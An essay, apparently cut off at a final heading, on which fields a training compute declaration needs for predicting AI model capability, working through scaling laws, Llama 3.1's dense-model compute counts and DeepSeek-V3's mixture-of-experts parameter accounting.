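# What a Training Compute Declaration Must Contain to Support Capability Prediction

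## How a count of training operations is turned into a prediction of capability

A training compute declaration is a formal statement by a company or a state of how much computation was used to train an artificial intelligence model. The figure is usually a total of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, a threshold that roughly fifty thousand A100s would reach in a week at peak speed.

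Training operations adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. Its training text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token. All later training of the same model is called post-training. It can include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

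A regulator deciding which models to examine first, or a government that holds another government's declaration under an agreement, may need to know what a model can do without having access to it. Such a reader (the assessor, from here on) usually asks for training compute because the figure is known early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers know whether a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. A cloud provider could also confirm the figure without seeing the model, and performance tends to rise with compute.

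The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cite convenience: compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, so a rule needs only one threshold. This is a problem for the assessor, because the two numbers affect the model differently and cannot be recovered from the total.

### The chain of inference

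The prediction takes four steps. The first estimates the model's parameters and training tokens from its FLOP. The second uses these to estimate the training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (lower is better). The third estimates results on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, from the loss. The fourth uses the benchmark results to get some idea of the capabilities that worry people, such as finding and exploiting security holes in software. Heim and Koessler describe much the same chain, add a final link from capabilities to risk, and conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of the correlations in the chain is perfect. Even the first step can fail badly, though it looks like simple bookkeeping.

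### From operations to parameters and tokens

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models, and in a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. That makes the operations easy to count. Almost every parameter is a weight in a matrix. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each weight multiplies one incoming number and the product goes into a running sum: two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, needs two more rounds of the same size, one to carry the error back to the layer before and one to find how the error depends on each weight. That is four further operations, so six in all. With P parameters and D training tokens,

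C ≈ 6PD

This formula leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it. Comparing tokens with one another takes operations that don't correspond to any parameter, and their share of the total grows with the context, the length of text that the model takes in at once. In the standard layout, the ratio of omitted to counted operations is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents one token). At a width of 8,192, a context of 8,192 tokens adds about 8% to the total, and one of 98,000 tokens doubles it. The European Commission attaches a condition on context length to the formula, but its footnote compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, when it should use the width. As worded, practically any language model meets the condition, however long its context.

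A developer can also count from the hardware and ignore the architecture:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, the training used about 10²³ FLOP. Any percentage error in the utilisation produces the same percentage error in the total. The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%.

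Neither formula can be reversed to recover its inputs. A declared total of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP fixes only the product of parameters and tokens, at 2.2 × 10²². To estimate the two separately, an assessor can assume a conventional ratio between them. The best-known ratio comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). They trained over 400 models and found that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute comes from raising parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20P, the formula becomes C = 120P², and the declared total gives a model of 33 billion parameters.

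A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is a fair guess for a developer who wants the lowest loss for the money, but many developers have other goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed budget, and that developers deliberately train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

### From parameters and tokens to loss

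Once the assessor has both numbers, a scaling law can turn them into a loss. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, and the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is now the loss. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can guess every next word of natural text. The second term is the penalty for having only P parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Each penalty shrinks as P or D grows, but increasing either number can lower the loss by no more than the size of its own term.

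*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot, and found that the formula's published constants did not fit them. A lead author on the 2022 work confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original values, before rounding, were 1.6934, 406.4, 0.3392, 410.7 and 0.2849. Anyone using the formula to divide compute between parameters and training tokens would get about 70 tokens per parameter from the old constants and about 20 from the new ones. Both sets were fitted to models that DeepMind had trained on its own text collection by early 2022.

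### Two models with the order reversed

The annex to the Commission's guidelines calculates the training compute of several small models without naming them. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and Model C has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens. The table applies the refitted formula to both and adds two hypothetical runs for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss |
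| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 0.224 | 0.055 | 2.10 |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.427 | 0.023 | 2.27 |
| Model C's compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 33 billion | 0.66 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.106 | 0.099 | 2.02 |
| Model C's loss at the least compute | 3.5 billion | 0.075 trillion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.231 | 0.219 | 2.27 |

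Model C used 1.7 times as much compute as Model A, but its predicted loss is higher because it is too small. Its token term is already close to zero. Even with unlimited text, its loss would fall only to 2.24, so more pretraining at that size would not match Model A's loss.

The third row shows the loss an assessor would predict for Model C from the total and the 20-token convention alone. This prediction is wrong by 0.24, when the formula puts Model C's loss only 0.45 above the floor E. The fourth row expresses the same error as effective compute, the compute a standard reference recipe would need to reach the same result. A well-balanced run reaches Model C's loss with about one eightieth of the operations. By comparison, a 30% error in the total changes the loss of a well-balanced run of this size by about 0.01. On these figures, an assessor gains far more from learning the parameter count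 than from a more precise total.

Model A has a lower predicted loss than Model C with either the refitted or the original constants. The original constants give 2.03 for Model A and 2.18 for Model C, which differ from the refitted values by 0.06 and 0.09. Extrapolation is a more serious concern. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Both models' parameter counts lie inside that range, but Model C's token count is 72 times the upper limit. The formula's errors mostly grow outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) reports that errors far outside the range are about three times those inside it on one set of runs and about six times on another. This problem does not change the order of A and C, because Model C's predicted loss would be higher even if its token term were zero.

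It may not hold for a different recipe, meaning different data, architecture or training method. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and others in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters depended on data quality. The 2022 runs also stopped before completing one pass through their data, whereas 36 trillion tokens may well include repeats. Losses are also comparable only when measured on the same test text, split into the same tokens. The comparison of 2.27 with 2.10 therefore shows the effect of the split between parameters and tokens when everything else is equal, and does not predict the losses anyone would measure on the two real models.

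### From loss to benchmark results

The clearest test of the link between compute and capability is Chinchilla, the model that gave the 2022 scaling law its popular name. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. A declaration limited to total FLOP would have been the same for both models, yet Chinchilla performed better. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

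The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. These predictions differ by less than 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. Small changes to the optimiser and the tokenizer may have contributed to the higher score. Errors of a few hundredths in predicted loss therefore matter when loss is used to predict benchmark scores. The MMLU difference is also an average over 57 subjects, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of them.

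Benchmark scores also don't change in proportion to loss. They usually follow an S-curve as models improve, flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling, so the same reduction in loss may leave a score unchanged or raise it a great deal. Heim and Koessler note apparent jumps, and some tasks on which larger models did worse for a while. Post-training makes capability even harder to predict from pretraining loss. They estimate that its effect can be equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, although when they wrote it usually used only around 1% of the pretraining compute. The formula for pretraining loss doesn't account for any of these effects.

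### Predicting scores from compute directly

Much of the empirical work relates scores directly to FLOP, without using loss. Erben and colleagues, who draw on a 2024 study by David Owen among others, report that compute allows some prediction of performance aggregated over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on an individual one. They call even the aggregate correlation weak once post-training is involved.

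*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models to explain why models trained with similar compute differ in capability. It found that benchmark results across all the models depend on a small number of underlying abilities, and that model families (models built to a common recipe) differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Compute therefore predicts capability well within a family, but to predict across families an assessor also needs each family's efficiency, which a FLOP total does not contain.

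*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, plots accuracy against training compute for two individual benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP scored no better than chance. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more noise. On both benchmarks, more recent models beat older ones trained with equal compute. The plots, and therefore the slopes, exclude many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because no estimate of their compute existed.

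The fullest treatment is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and that the score follows an S-curve in the gap between capability and difficulty. Compute plays no part in constructing the scale. When they then plotted capability against compute, it rose about linearly with the logarithm:

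capability = k · ln(FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute within one training recipe, and b measures the quality of the recipe. There was enough data to estimate k for three families of Meta's Llama models, and the estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At those values, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.28 to 0.46 units, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. However, the three families taken separately are consistent with anything from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

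That range is a problem for anyone who wants to predict capability from a FLOP total. The refitted loss formula puts Model A about 14 times ahead of Model C in effective compute. At sixfold a year, a recipe a year and a half newer would cancel that lead; at fiftyfold, eight months would be enough. This estimate is rough because it combines a scale based on loss with one based on benchmark scores, but it suggests that a model's date and recipe can matter more than the difference in size that dominated the example.

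### From benchmarks to capabilities of concern

A general index predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, though these correlations are somewhat inflated because the index includes those benchmarks. The exceptions tend to depend on the developer. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several did worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

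The same pattern appears among the top models of 2026. According to a September entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. An assessor worried about automated hacking would care more about the software engineering scores, and even a perfect prediction of the general index would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for software engineering.

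The time horizon, a measure developed at the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. It can be used to check whether benchmarks predict performance on longer tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their aggregate capability scale to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both figures, and tested it on the rest. The scale accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizon less accurately than a flat average. An aggregate therefore predicts performance on longer tasks better than most single benchmarks do, at least for the kind of tasks METR measures, many of which involve software.

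The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's time horizons directly against estimated training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with about five times the task length. The hedge in the title is warranted because developers improved their training recipes over the same years in which they added compute, so the slope reflects both changes. The fivefold figure would be wrong for a declared model whose recipe is much better or worse than was usual for its date, and the compute total would not show whether the prediction was too high or too low.

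## Llama 3.1: one dense model counted in two ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 as three dense models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published most of what an assessor needs to count their training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the architecture, token count, chip type and utilisation. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that carries Meta's model card, adds the chip-hours. Anyone can therefore count the largest model's training compute from its architecture and token count, count it again from the hardware data, and check whether the results agree.

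### The count from the architecture

Meta pretrained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six operations per parameter per token give

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the European threshold.

The attention operations missing from the formula add about 4% to its result at the model's width of 16,384 and the context of 8,192 tokens that Meta used for most of the training. Meta then trained on about 800 billion tokens with longer contexts, increasing the length in six steps to 131,072 tokens, where these operations add 67%. In a more detailed count, Erben and colleagues put about 5% of the training at the full length and arrived at 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula gives.

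It is less clear whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion used for long-context training. Meta's paper describes this training in one place as a stage that follows the 15.6-trillion-token run, and in another as the last part of pretraining. If the 800 billion tokens are extra, the simple formula gives 5% more compute. Both discrepancies are well within the 30% error that the European Commission tolerates, and declaring the token count and context length for each stage would remove them.

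### The count from the hardware

The model card lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter model. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format for which Meta reports its utilisation. The chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they had run at peak for all those hours. The two counts agree if the utilisation was 35%.

Meta reports utilization of 38% to 43%, which gives a hardware count of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10% to 25% above the architecture count. Most of the difference arises because Meta's figure measures how fast the chips worked while training was running, and training ran for only a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Nine tenths of 41% is 37%, which gives 4.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the detailed count by Erben and colleagues. The match is partly luck, since "over 90%" is only a lower bound and the model card does not divide the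 hours between stages of training. Even so, it makes a large block of undeclared training within those hours unlikely.

Utilisation falls below 100% whenever a chip's arithmetic units have nothing to work on. Often the numbers they need are still on the way from the chip's memory, or from another chip. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so Meta spread it over many, with different layers on different chips, much like an assembly line. Chips at the end of the line sit idle until the first results reach them, and chips at the front sit idle once their part is done. If the line has S stations, each holding V separate slices of the model, and a batch of training text comes in M pieces, the ratio of idle time to working time is

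(S − 1) / (V · M).

Chips therefore spend less time waiting when each batch is split into more pieces. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each copy of the model processed 16 sequences per batch instead of 32, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Utilisation was 38% with the longest contexts.

Restarts also took time. A single failed chip can force the whole job to restart, and over 54 days Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. It traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Midday heat changed the training speed by 1% to 2%.

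An assessor with only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, which gives 2.2 to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for this model. Not knowing the number format would widen the FLOP range, because the chip's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

The hardware count can also rise with no effect on the model. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. A developer short of memory can discard them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The chips perform a third more operations, but the model is no more capable, because the recomputed values are the same as the discarded ones. Meta did not need to recompute activations when training at a context of 8,192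 tokens.

Meta uses model FLOP utilisation, which excludes such repeated work, but a figure from activity counters on the chips would include it. A run with full recomputation could have a utilisation of 40% by the first measure and 53% by the second, so a declared percentage is of little use without its definition.

### What agreement between the counts can establish

The declared utilisation is not independent evidence. A benchmarking page by NVIDIA, which makes the H100, gives the standard calculation: multiply the number of sequences in a batch by the model's operations per sequence, then divide by the product of the time per step, the number of chips and their peak speed. The hardware count multiplies utilisation by chips, time and peak speed, so these terms cancel and leave the operations implied by the architecture. If a developer overstated the parameter count, both totals would rise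 by the same factor and still agree.

The chip-hours are better evidence, because a cloud provider can confirm them. An assessor can calculate the utilisation that the declared parameters and tokens would require and judge whether it is plausible. The required utilisation is clearly plausible for the 405-billion-parameter model, but less so for the smaller models. Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens each, and the card lists 7.0 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the smallest. These figures require 25% utilisation for the 70-billion-parameter model and only 14% for the smallest, which is below the usual range. Attention takes a larger share of the work in a narrow model, but including it at the standard context raises the 14% only to about 16%. Either the smallest model ran inefficiently, or some of the hours went to other work. An assessor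 who applied the 405-billion-parameter model's 35% utilisation to the smallest model's chip-hours would get 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the architecture count.

Erben and colleagues compared the two counts for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. The counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the regression between them had an R² of 0.897. The average gap is more useful than the R², because an R² near 0.9 is easy to reach when the models' totals span several orders of magnitude, even if individual pairs differ by a factor of two.

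They propose that regulators require both counts and compare the threshold with a mean of the two. The main text uses the geometric mean, √(ab), and the annex uses the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). The choice of mean hardly matters when the counts differ by a factor of 1.4, since the results are 1.18 and 1.17 times the lower count. When the counts differ by a factor of ten, the results are 3.2 and 1.8 times the lower count. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower count, so a developer who understates one count benefits more from it.

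The two counts side by side are more useful for predicting capability than either mean. A mean corresponds to no particular number of parameters and tokens, and it hides the gap between the counts, which might have prompted a question. Erben and colleagues want regulators to look at the gap, but their example of an implausible gap is a factor of more than ten, which seems generous when the average is 1.4. They also concede that comparing counts cannot detect fraud, because a developer can make false figures consistent.

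### Three sizes, one amount of text

Meta trained all three models on about the same amount of text, so the ratio of tokens to parameters varies almost fiftyfold between them. The table gives the loss that the refitted formula predicts for each model and for a hypothetical model trained with the same compute at the conventional 20 tokens per parameter. The scores are those Meta reported for the fine-tuned models.

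| Model | FLOP | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Predicted loss at 20 tokens per parameter | MMLU | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1,875 | 2.02 | 1.97 | 73.0% | 32.8% |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 214 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 86.0% | 46.7% |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 88.6% | 51.1% |

Meta chose the size of the largest model to minimize loss for its compute budget. It trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and extrapolated to an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice the conventional 20. An assessor who assumed 20 would infer 563 billion parameters from the declared total, which is far too many, but the predicted loss would be off by only about 0.001. The error is small because, as Meta observed in its experiments, the loss near the optimum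 depends less on the exact split between parameters and tokens as the budget grows.

For the smallest model, however, the same assessor would infer 77 billion parameters from the total of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly ten times the actual number. Meta overtrained this model, meaning it used far more tokens than would minimize loss for that compute. By the formula, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 660 billion tokens would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of the FLOP. Doubling the small model's tokens would double its compute and lower the predicted loss by only 0.007.

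Developers accept this because a small model takes less compute to run. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 33-billion-parameter model would need four times as much. The smaller model takes an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train but saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processes, so it uses less compute overall after about 12 trillion tokens. A widely used model may well process that many in its lifetime. The smaller model also runs on cheaper hardware.

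These losses are again extrapolations, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the formula's upper limit and Meta used a different training recipe. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the small Llama model, but split it almost optimally between parameters and data, so the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, 1.97 against 2.02. On MMLU, however, the Llama model scored 69.4% with five worked examples in the prompt, against Chinchilla's 67.6%. Two years of better data and methods, together with fine-tuning, more than made up for Llama's less efficient split.

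Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller models during post-training, so those models' scores do not reflect their own FLOP alone.

### Whether an overtrained model remains predictable

Overtraining would be a serious obstacle for an assessor if it made the loss erratic. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that it does not. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Writing M for that ratio, they rearranged the usual loss formula into

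L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) · C^−η

where C is the compute and a, b and η are constants fitted to the results. At any fixed M, the part of the loss above E falls by the same proportion each time compute doubles. Overtraining raises the whole curve without changing that rate of improvement.

To test this, they fitted the formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. That run took 300 times as much compute as all five small runs together. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss.

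Benchmark results were harder to predict. After adding a larger run to the fit, Gadre and colleagues predicted the same model's average error over 17 tasks to within 3.6%. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at the ordinary ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, they predicted the average to within 0.05% on one text collection, but without the added run the prediction was off by more than 10%. Predictions for single tasks at that model size were off by 2% to 82%, depending on the task and the training text.

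Meta forecast its flagship's accuracy on one benchmark, a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge, and underestimated it only slightly. It used its small runs and the older Llama 2 models to relate compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, and that loss to accuracy. But the flagship was close to the optimal ratio, and Meta had access to the small runs. Neither result covers a model like the smallest Llama, whose ratio is about three times the highest that Gadre and colleagues tried.

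They also did not look at what happens after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did so in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* and found cases where more pretraining made the final model worse. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for every copy and averaged three fine-tuning runs.

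Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens beat the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse than the other on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. It performed about as well as the copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which had used half as much compute.

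The saved copies came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged it, and beyond some number of tokens the added damage outweighed the gain from further pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and with higher fine-tuning learning rates the turning point came after fewer pretraining tokens.

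How far this applies to commercial models is unclear. In OLMo-1B, the decline began beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama's smallest model falls between them, at 1,875, but nobody has established that this ratio determines whether the decline occurs, and Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. An effect of 2% or 3% is also small next to the fivefold error in effective compute that comes from not knowing the model's size. Still, an assessor can't assume that extra pretraining compute always improves the model people will use.

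### The fields that Llama 3.1 shows to be necessary

Parameters and pretraining tokens, declared separately, give an assessor most of the information needed and make a declared compute total redundant. Ideally, the declaration lists tokens by stage, with the context length of each, though for the flagship this detail changes the compute estimate by only 5% to 10%.

Chip type, number format and chip-hours improve the prediction very little once the parameters and tokens are known, but they belong in a declaration because someone other than the developer can confirm them. To make the two compute counts comparable, the developer also has to divide the chip-hours by stage, state how utilisation was measured and whether it includes recomputation, and give the share of time lost to interruptions. Dividing the chip-hours by stage might have explained the 14% utilisation of the smallest Llama model.

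Meta discloses least about its training data. It gives the proportions of the text (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual), but Erben and colleagues note that the information about the dataset is incomplete. Meta credits the model's gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better and more varied data and to greater scale, but a compute declaration covers only scale.

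## DeepSeek-V3: active parameters and low-precision arithmetic

In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, one parameter count determines both the model's size and its computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model needs two counts because it uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of this kind, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which complicates estimating training compute from the hardware.

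### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. The feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters and do most of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many separate blocks, called experts, and adds a router that scores how well each expert suits each token. The router sends the token only to the highest-scoring experts, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

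DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts. Each of those 58 layers has 256 routed experts, of which a token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses. Each expert has about 44 million parameters. Together, the experts account for about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but only 23 billion of the 37 billion active for each token. Most of the other 14 billion active parameters are in the attention layers.

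Without load balancing, a router may keep choosing the same few experts, leaving the others with little training. DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score, lowering the correction after a training step in which the expert was overloaded and raising it after one in which the expert was underloaded. With the load spread evenly, each routed expert trains on one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens. So a parameter that is inactive for one token is still trained on many others.

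### One run, two totals

Six operations per parameter per token give

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

with active parameters, and

6 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

with total parameters. The European threshold of 10²⁵ lies between them.

The lower figure is correct because an expert performs no multiplications for a token it doesn't receive. The reported chip-hours are also too few for the higher figure. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pretraining on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale in China. If the H800 has the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, or twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. To reach 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have had to run at three times their 8-bit peak.

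The European Commission defines P in its training compute formula as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for "some dense" models. For any other model, the provider counts the operations in a full pass, which involve only the active parameters. Erben and colleagues explicitly recommend using active parameters. A provider who overlooked the word "dense" and used total parameters would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of 18.

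The lower figure is a little too low. DeepSeek-V3's attention is wide for a model with so few active parameters, and at the pretraining context of 4,096 tokens, the operations the formula omits add about 14%. DeepSeek also trained an extra module that predicts the token after next and can be discarded when training ends. This adds roughly another 4%, for a total of about 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two later phases with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens processed less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining but took 4.5% as many chip-hours.

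### What the inactive parameters add

DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU and 59.1% on GPQA. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 88.6% and 51.1% with more than eleven times the compute. V3's inactive parameters should help its scores. Different tokens use different experts, so the model can store more information than 37 billion parameters could hold, with almost no extra compute per token. But the inactive parameters probably explain only part of the result, because the two companies used different data and methods, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

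The refitted loss formula for dense models gives a rough range for the benefit. A dense model trained on as many tokens as V3 would reach a loss of 1.95 with 37 billion parameters and 1.89 with 671 billion. V3's loss should fall between the two if a mixture of experts is at least as good as a dense model of its active size and no better than one of its total size. The second assumption comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), which considers it unlikely that a sparse model would beat a dense one with the same total parameter count. Well-balanced dense runs would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the first loss and about 6 × 10²⁵ to reach the second. V3's effective compute is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 40, even with both parameter counts known. Narrowing that range requires a scaling law fitted to mixtures of experts.

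Krajewski and colleagues fitted one to over 100 runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Each expert layer had 64 times as many parameters as a token used. They varied the granularity G, which is the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, a token goes to eight small experts instead of one large one, and the number of active parameters stays the same. With P now standing for total parameters, their law is

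L = c + (a + g/G^γ)/P^α + b/D^β

where c, a, g, b and the exponents are fitted constants. On the fitted values, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss about as much as doubling the total parameters. In one timing test, however, 8 was the best setting, because at 16 the cost of routing outweighed the gain.

From this law they predict that a well-configured mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that this advantage exceeds a factor of 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP. With about one parameter in 64 active, none of their mixture-of-experts runs can have used even 10²⁰ FLOP, so the second prediction needs caution. The fit also puts the lowest possible loss at 0.47, against 1.82 in the refitted formula for dense models. The two formulas describe different text, but with a minimum this low, the predicted loss can keep falling over a very large range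 of compute.

DeepSeek-V3 could not save a factor of 40 in compute either. A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same tokens, would take only 18 times as much compute, and Krajewski and colleagues' own assumption implies that V3 is unlikely to beat that model.

Researchers disagree about whether the advantage grows with scale. A 2022 study by Clark and others concluded that mixtures of experts are more efficient only up to a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to the study's use of the same 130 billion training tokens for every model, which left the large ones undertrained. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when adding experts changes mainly the constants of a scaling law rather than its exponents. In that case, the saving would be closer to a fixed factor, and an assessor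 could measure it on small models and apply it to large ones.

### Equal compute and equal size, different loss

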